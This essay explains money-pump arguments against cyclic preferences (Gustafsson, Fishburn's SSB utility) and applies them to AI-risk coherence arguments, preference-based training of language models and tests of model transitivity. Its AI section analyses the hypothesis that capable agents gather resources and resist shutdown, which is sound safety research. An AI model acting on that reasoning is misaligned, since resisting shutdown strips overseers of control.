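Resolute choice means carrying out an earlier plan even when one's present preferences favour departing from it. A resolute agent could plan to refuse every offer in the Upfront Money Pump, keep A at the third choice although it prefers C, and pay nothing. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference for C already reflects everything the agent cares about. The plan was a good way to avoid ending up with A less a penny, but by the third choice that outcome is no longer possible, and the only alternative to A is C, which the agent prefers.

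A defender can point out that the resolute agent ends up with A, while the agent that follows its preferences at each step ends up with A less a penny. The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that some money-pump arguments combine two standards of success. One judges an agent by its preferences among the options still open at each moment, and the other by its preferences among the options open at the start. Gustafsson sees no problem in requiring both, since an expected-utility maximizer never has to choose between them. But someone who accepts only the second standard can consistently be resolute and keep cyclic preferences.

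An agent might also avoid acting against its preferences by changing them when it adopts the plan, so that it prefers A at the third choice. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the money-pump argument, since the agent escapes only by giving up its cyclic preferences. If the agent instead binds itself so that it cannot take C, it uses an option that was not in the original problem and may cost more than a penny. The agent might also value keeping to its plan for its own sake. Gustafsson replies that merely having made a plan gives no reason to follow it. A milder policy is to follow a plan unless one prefers to depart from it, but this fails here because the agent prefers to take C.

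### Other ways to avoid paying

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has defended self-regulation, which means avoiding, where possible, any step that might lead to an outcome the agent would not have chosen directly from all the available plans. A self-regulating agent would not choose A less a penny when A is free, so it refuses the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson answers that the backward induction argument still shows this refusal to be irrational. Ahmed responds that the agent at least avoids exploitation, but Gustafsson considers this beside the point because the argument is about whether the preferences are rational. Ahmed's response is a good but incomplete answer to the charge of exploitability, because the pump with the delayed draw, which Gustafsson designed for this kind of agent, still exploits it. In that pump, the agent can end up only with m less a penny or m less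 two pence. It would choose neither over m, so self-regulation rules out neither, and the agent pays the penny.

Loomes and Sugden based their reply to the money pump on an extension of regret theory to choices among more than two options. They concluded that the agent cannot be pumped into bankruptcy, but Gustafsson thinks a single payment is enough to show irrationality, because what matters is that the agent is exploited, not how much it loses. Loomes and Sugden also argue that the agent can refuse to pay for something if it would regret not having kept it for free. Gustafsson objects that this regret concerns the earlier decision to give the thing up, which refusing to pay won't undo.

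The essay *Generalizing Foundations of Decision Theory II* explains that the economist John Quiggin's version of regret theory avoids the money pump by requiring a seller to keep all earlier offers open. An agent that can always return to an earlier option for free never needs to pay for it. This doesn't protect the agent from sellers who withdraw their offers.

Behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps, and as opportunistic as possible, while meeting none of the standard consistency conditions. Two extra conditions are enough to restore both a single ranking and a principle closely related to independence. This doesn't refute Gustafsson's argument, which also makes assumptions about how the agent reasons, but it does mean that avoiding loss can't rule out cyclic preferences without those assumptions.

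Bell's suggestion about regret gives the agent another way to avoid exploitation. Suppose that A less a penny is a different outcome depending on whether the agent could have had A for free. The agent can then prefer B to A less a penny when A was free, but prefer A less a penny to B when it was not, and so refuse to pay in the Upfront Money Pump. To limit such descriptions, Gustafsson proposes to treat two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This lets us distinguish staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering, which may be cowardly, from staying at home when the alternative was Rome, which is not, since a person may reasonably care about the difference. But Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care for its own sake about having been pumped, since the lost opportunity is a sunk cost. This judgement conflicts with Loomes and Sugden's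 defence of regret, and Gustafsson acknowledges that a purely formal theory of rationality would not include it.

### What the argument assumes

Gustafsson's case against cycles rests on six assumptions:

- If an agent prefers one option to another, it would still prefer it at some small cost.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept by refusing every offer.
- A rational agent uses backward induction, at least where it has made no irrational choice so far.
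- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on earlier plans or lost opportunities.
- If preferences would force an agent to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational even if that situation never arises.
- The series of offers is possible for the options in the cycle.

The dice satisfy the first and last assumptions, since a small fee leaves the cycle intact and a seller can make the offers. Fishburn's complaint about strategy and deception makes most sense as a rejection of the fifth assumption. Someone who never meets such a seller loses nothing by having cyclic preferences. Gustafsson replies that a person's rationality should not depend on luck. A resolute agent rejects the fourth assumption, because its plan gives it a reason to refuse C that it would otherwise lack.

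None of these assumptions is specifically about cycles, and similar pumps work against transitive agents that violate independence. The agent that made the Allais choices preferred q′, a 10% chance of $5 million, to p′, an 11% chance of $1 million. Suppose it owns q′ in the form of an 11% chance of winning a ticket, which then pays $5 million with probability 10/11. A seller offers to go away for a small fee. If the agent refuses and wins the ticket, the seller will offer it $1 million for certain in exchange. With the φ values used for the Allais choices, the agent would accept, because the comparison favours the million by

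(1/11) × 11 − (10/11) × 1 = 1/11.

If the agent refuses to pay the fee, it therefore gets p′. It prefers q′ to p′, so it pays the fee to keep what it already had. A resolute agent would refuse to pay and, if it won the ticket, would keep the ticket. Anyone who defends the Allais choices in this way can use the same defense for a preference cycle against the Upfront Money Pump.

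## Whether the theory weakens coherence arguments about AI

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue about what rationality requires. Some researchers who study the risks of AI use them to make a prediction about highly capable AI systems. Their coherence argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that does not maximize expected utility can lose things it values and get nothing in return.
2. Highly capable AI agents will not accept such losses.
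3. So highly capable AI agents will maximize expected utility, or at least behave as if they do.

The conclusion matters for safety because an agent that consistently pursues a goal may have reason to gather resources and to resist a shutdown.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates the argument with pizza. Someone with cyclic preferences among toppings makes three swaps, one of which costs a penny, and ends up with the original slice. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, since refusing every swap would have been strictly better. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if people never see a powerful machine waste anything in this way, it may make sense for them to think of it as having consistent preferences.

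In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), written for other mathematicians, Lionel Levine gives a more cautious version of the argument. He writes that agents with intransitive preferences will pay to trade around a cycle, so competition may select for agents that behave as if they were maximizing something. Both authors describe the standard money pump, which fails against an agent that knows the offers in advance. The Upfront Money Pump would support their argument better because it works on such an agent.

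### Armstrong's exchange with a reader

Fishburn's theory entered this debate in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Money pumping* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong. Armstrong claimed that people are vulnerable to money pumps only to the extent that they depart from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He distinguished two kinds of pump. Strong pumps return the agent to its starting position, so the seller can repeat them. Weak pumps leave the agent where it would have been without trading, after some lotteries have paid out. For agents with complete and continuous preferences, he proved that only transitive agents are immune to strong pumps, and that a transitive agent is immune to weak pumps exactly when it satisfies independence.

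A reader raised Fishburn's objection that an agent with intransitive preferences could choose a maximal lottery. Armstrong replied that he could still money-pump such an agent if he were the only trader, he offered only the pure options, and the agent never changed its preferences after realizing what he was doing. He called these conditions restrictive.

Armstrong conceded more than he needed to, because in the Upfront Money Pump an SSB agent that chooses one step at a time pays even though it can make its own mixtures by tossing a coin. The reader was right, more narrowly, that an agent can give up expected utility and still have a principled way to choose from a cycle.

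In the same discussion, Armstrong suggested that people who know about money pumps and want to avoid them will act more like expected-utility maximizers. This prediction is about how people respond to sellers, and it could come true without their underlying preferences changing.

### Exploitation without a theorem

No theorem establishes that every agent that departs from expected utility is open to avoidable losses, although Yudkowsky writes of a large family of "coherence theorems". Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects four axioms with a utility function and does not concern losses. The complete class theorem shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The case for the axioms rests on money-pump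 arguments, which need further assumptions about how an agent reasons.

Incomplete preferences show how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose a person torn between law and medicine turns down a law job for a medical one, and is then offered the same law job at a slightly lower salary. They have no preference between the medical job and the lower-paid law job, so they might switch and end up with something worse than the job they first turned down. Critics of the coherence argument propose a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. Under this policy the person stays in medicine, which conflicts with none of their preferences.

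The policy works generally for agents that foresee their offers and whose strict preferences are transitive. Suppose it forbids an option F because F is worse than X, which the agent turned down earlier. Anything worse than F is also worse than X, so the policy forbids that too. The agent therefore never has to pass up a forbidden option for a permitted one that it likes less. Because the agent foresees its offers, it also avoids reaching a point where the policy forbids every option.

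The same policy protects the agent with the dice from the Upfront Money Pump, but only by making it act against a preference. By the third choice, the agent has turned down both A less a penny and B. The policy forbids C, which is worse than B, and allows A, which is better than both. The agent therefore keeps A, although it prefers C. Foreseeing this, it refuses B at the second choice and refuses to pay at the first. The general proof fails because A is worse than C and C is worse than B, yet A is better than B. For an agent with cyclic preferences, the policy amounts to resolute choice.

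Fishburn's theory keeps completeness, so an SSB agent can't have incomplete preferences, which are the easier way to avoid the coherence argument. Incomplete preferences are therefore a more serious problem for the argument than SSB utility is.

The same difference appears in preferences that violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C. An SSB agent must then be indifferent between A and C. If an extra penny improves C in every comparison, the agent prefers C plus a penny to A. As long as the penny is too small to overturn the agent's preference for B over C, its preferences form a cycle that a seller can exploit. An agent with incomplete preferences may still have no preference between A and C plus a penny.

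### How strong the pressure is

Capable agents might keep cyclic preferences even if those preferences are exploitable. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, an agent would make itself coherent only if, roughly, it could detect the inconsistency, faced a realistic chance of loss large enough to make the problem a priority, responded by wanting to become coherent, and could change its preferences. Its creators could also make it coherent, though they might care more about matching its preferences to their own. Grace concludes that some forces push agents towards coherence, but "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant".

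It is doubtful that an SSB agent would actually lose money to a money pump. To run the Upfront Money Pump, a seller must know the agent's preferences, control which offers it gets, and deal with it before the agent can commit to a plan. Gustafsson's argument requires only that such a seller be possible, but competition removes only agents that actually lose. So Gustafsson could be right about rationality, and the coherence argument could still fail as a prediction about AI.

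An agent that notices the problem can fix it in more than one way. Suppose the agent with the dice can rewrite itself. It could adopt the ranking A, then C, then B, and would then leave the Upfront Money Pump with A without paying anything. Or it could keep its cyclic preferences and make itself carry out its best plan, which gives it the maximal lottery m. It is indifferent between m and A, and becoming an expected-utility maximizer can't get it anything it prefers to m. This assumes that the seller makes the same offers whichever fix the agent chooses. The threat of exploitation therefore gives the agent a reason to change how it carries out plans, but no particular reason to give up its cyclic preferences.

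Yudkowsky's weaker conclusion, that an agent which never visibly wastes anything will look coherent, has a similar gap. Suppose an agent is offered fresh dice each day and chooses A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C over A on Wednesday. It has wasted nothing, but an observer cannot fit its choices to a single ranking of the dice.

### Goals without a ranking

Maximizing expected utility does not by itself make an agent goal-directed. AI Impacts credits AI researcher Rohin Shah with observing that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, such as one that rates the exact history it produces above every other. Grace still expects more coherent agents to be more goal-directed in practice, because they waste less effort working against themselves. Her example is a company that cycles through three chief executives, where one tries to expand into textiles and the next cuts everything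 outside the core business.

An agent can also pursue goals without maximizing expected utility. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) gives an algorithm that finds the best plan for an SSB agent acting over a fixed number of steps in an environment governed partly by chance. The algorithm treats the problem as a game between plans, and the best plan may be randomized. The paper tests it on a popular television contest. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) extends the approach to agents that learn by trial and error.

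Planning of this kind is harder than under expected utility, because part of a best plan need not be the best choice once the agent reaches that part. *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) shows that finding the best plan without randomizing is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. An efficient method exists if the agent may randomize. A capable AI system could therefore plan with cyclic preferences if it can commit to the plan.

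Such a system could have the same reasons to seek resources as an expected-utility maximizer. Any of the three dice with £10 added to its payoffs is certain to beat all three original dice, so the system prefers to have the extra money whichever die it ends up with. If a shutdown would leave it with nothing, it prefers every die to a shutdown. Its preferences are cyclic only among the dice, so the cycle doesn't make it less willing than other agents to acquire money or stay switched on.

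### Training on cyclic preferences

AI developers already use Fishburn's mathematics to train language models. In the usual method, annotators say which of two responses they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model that gives each response a single score, and train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. Single scores can't represent a cycle, but the annotators' combined preferences may contain one even if each annotator is consistent.

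*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Ana ranks three colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. With the usual method, chance variation in training would probably give one colour a slightly higher score, and the model would then favour it for no good reason. The maximal lottery gives each colour a probability of 1/3. The paper proves that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses people prefer to those of any rival, approximates this lottery. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two coincide for a single prompt when developers leave out the usual penalty for departing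 from the original model. The majority margin between two responses serves as φ.

General preference models go further and learn a skew-symmetric comparison directly from the data. In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), citing Fishburn, represent each response by coordinates in several planes, compare two responses within each plane, and add up the weighted results. They trained versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's responses against GPT-4 Turbo's own. The version with three planes had a length-adjusted win rate of 56.51%, compared with 41.92% for similar training that gave each response a single score.

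Cycles probably explain little of this gain. A single plane can represent a cycle, since three responses spaced evenly around a circle each beat the next by the same amount, but the win rate with one plane was only 44.21%. Two older training methods did slightly worse with the larger general preference model than with single scores. Most of the improvement seems to come from keeping several qualities of a response separate during training, so that the model can't succeed by exaggerating just one.

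A cyclic training signal doesn't necessarily produce a model with cyclic preferences. A model trained on Ana, Bob and Carla's rankings might name each colour a third of the time without preferring any colour to another. Training on single scores doesn't guarantee transitive preferences either. Levine notes that agents trained to maximize a reward often don't adopt that reward as their goal. Researchers therefore have to test trained models' choices to find out whether their preferences are transitive.

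### Whether language models choose transitively

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues modelled language models' choices by giving each option a score plus random noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, object that this treats every cycle as noise around one ranking. They asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They presented every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

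If each option had one score with independent noise, a model that usually picks X over Y and Y over Z would have to pick X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues found significant violations of this condition for every model and task, even with the wording and order held fixed. A model can violate it without having cyclic preferences. If it makes the first two choices 90% of the time and the third 60% of the time, it violates the condition, although its usual choices fit a ranking. Chawla and colleagues also found cycles. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

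They suggest that each model switches between several consistent rankings, much as a group of voters can have cyclic majorities. On the runaway-car task, their estimate of the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. This explanation is testable because any single ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so a model that switches between rankings can follow the cycle in at most two-thirds of its choices on average. An SSB agent that always picks the option it prefers would follow the cycle every time.

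Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether switching between rankings could explain moral choices. They gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as disloyalty or cruelty, and asked which was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, covering six levels of severity in two presentation orders, which made 60 sets in total:

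| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking fits the likelier choice in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking fits at least 90% of choices in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| A mixture of rankings fits the choice probabilities | 13 of 60 |

In the 24 sets that failed the first condition, the more likely choices contained at least one cycle. The low number in the last row is evidence against switching between rankings as a general explanation, though the models and questions differed from those of Chawla and colleagues. Averaging can hide the problem, since four of the five models appeared to have a transitive ranking when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its 12 sets.

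These cycles are not good evidence that the models have SSB preferences. In 26 of 30 comparisons, reversing the order of presentation changed the model's ranking or, where cycles prevented a ranking, changed the cycles. Choices that depend on the order violate skew-symmetry, so they violate both Fishburn's theory and expected utility. To test his theory properly, experimenters would also have to offer the models mixtures of the options in a cycle.

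Choices about money and gambles look more orderly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports high transitivity across the models it covers. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models against two statistical models of transitive choice, and only Llama 3 8B Instruct violated both.

Models also seem to be more coherent when they reason before answering. Wasson and colleagues read each answer from the first word fragment a model produced, before it could reason. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and found that models that reason first do so more often. Without other instructions, these models also tend to maximize expected gains. These results fit the prediction that more capable systems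 will be more coherent, but they don't show that pressure from exploitation made the models coherent. The models may just have learned to calculate expected values, which is the standard method for such problems.
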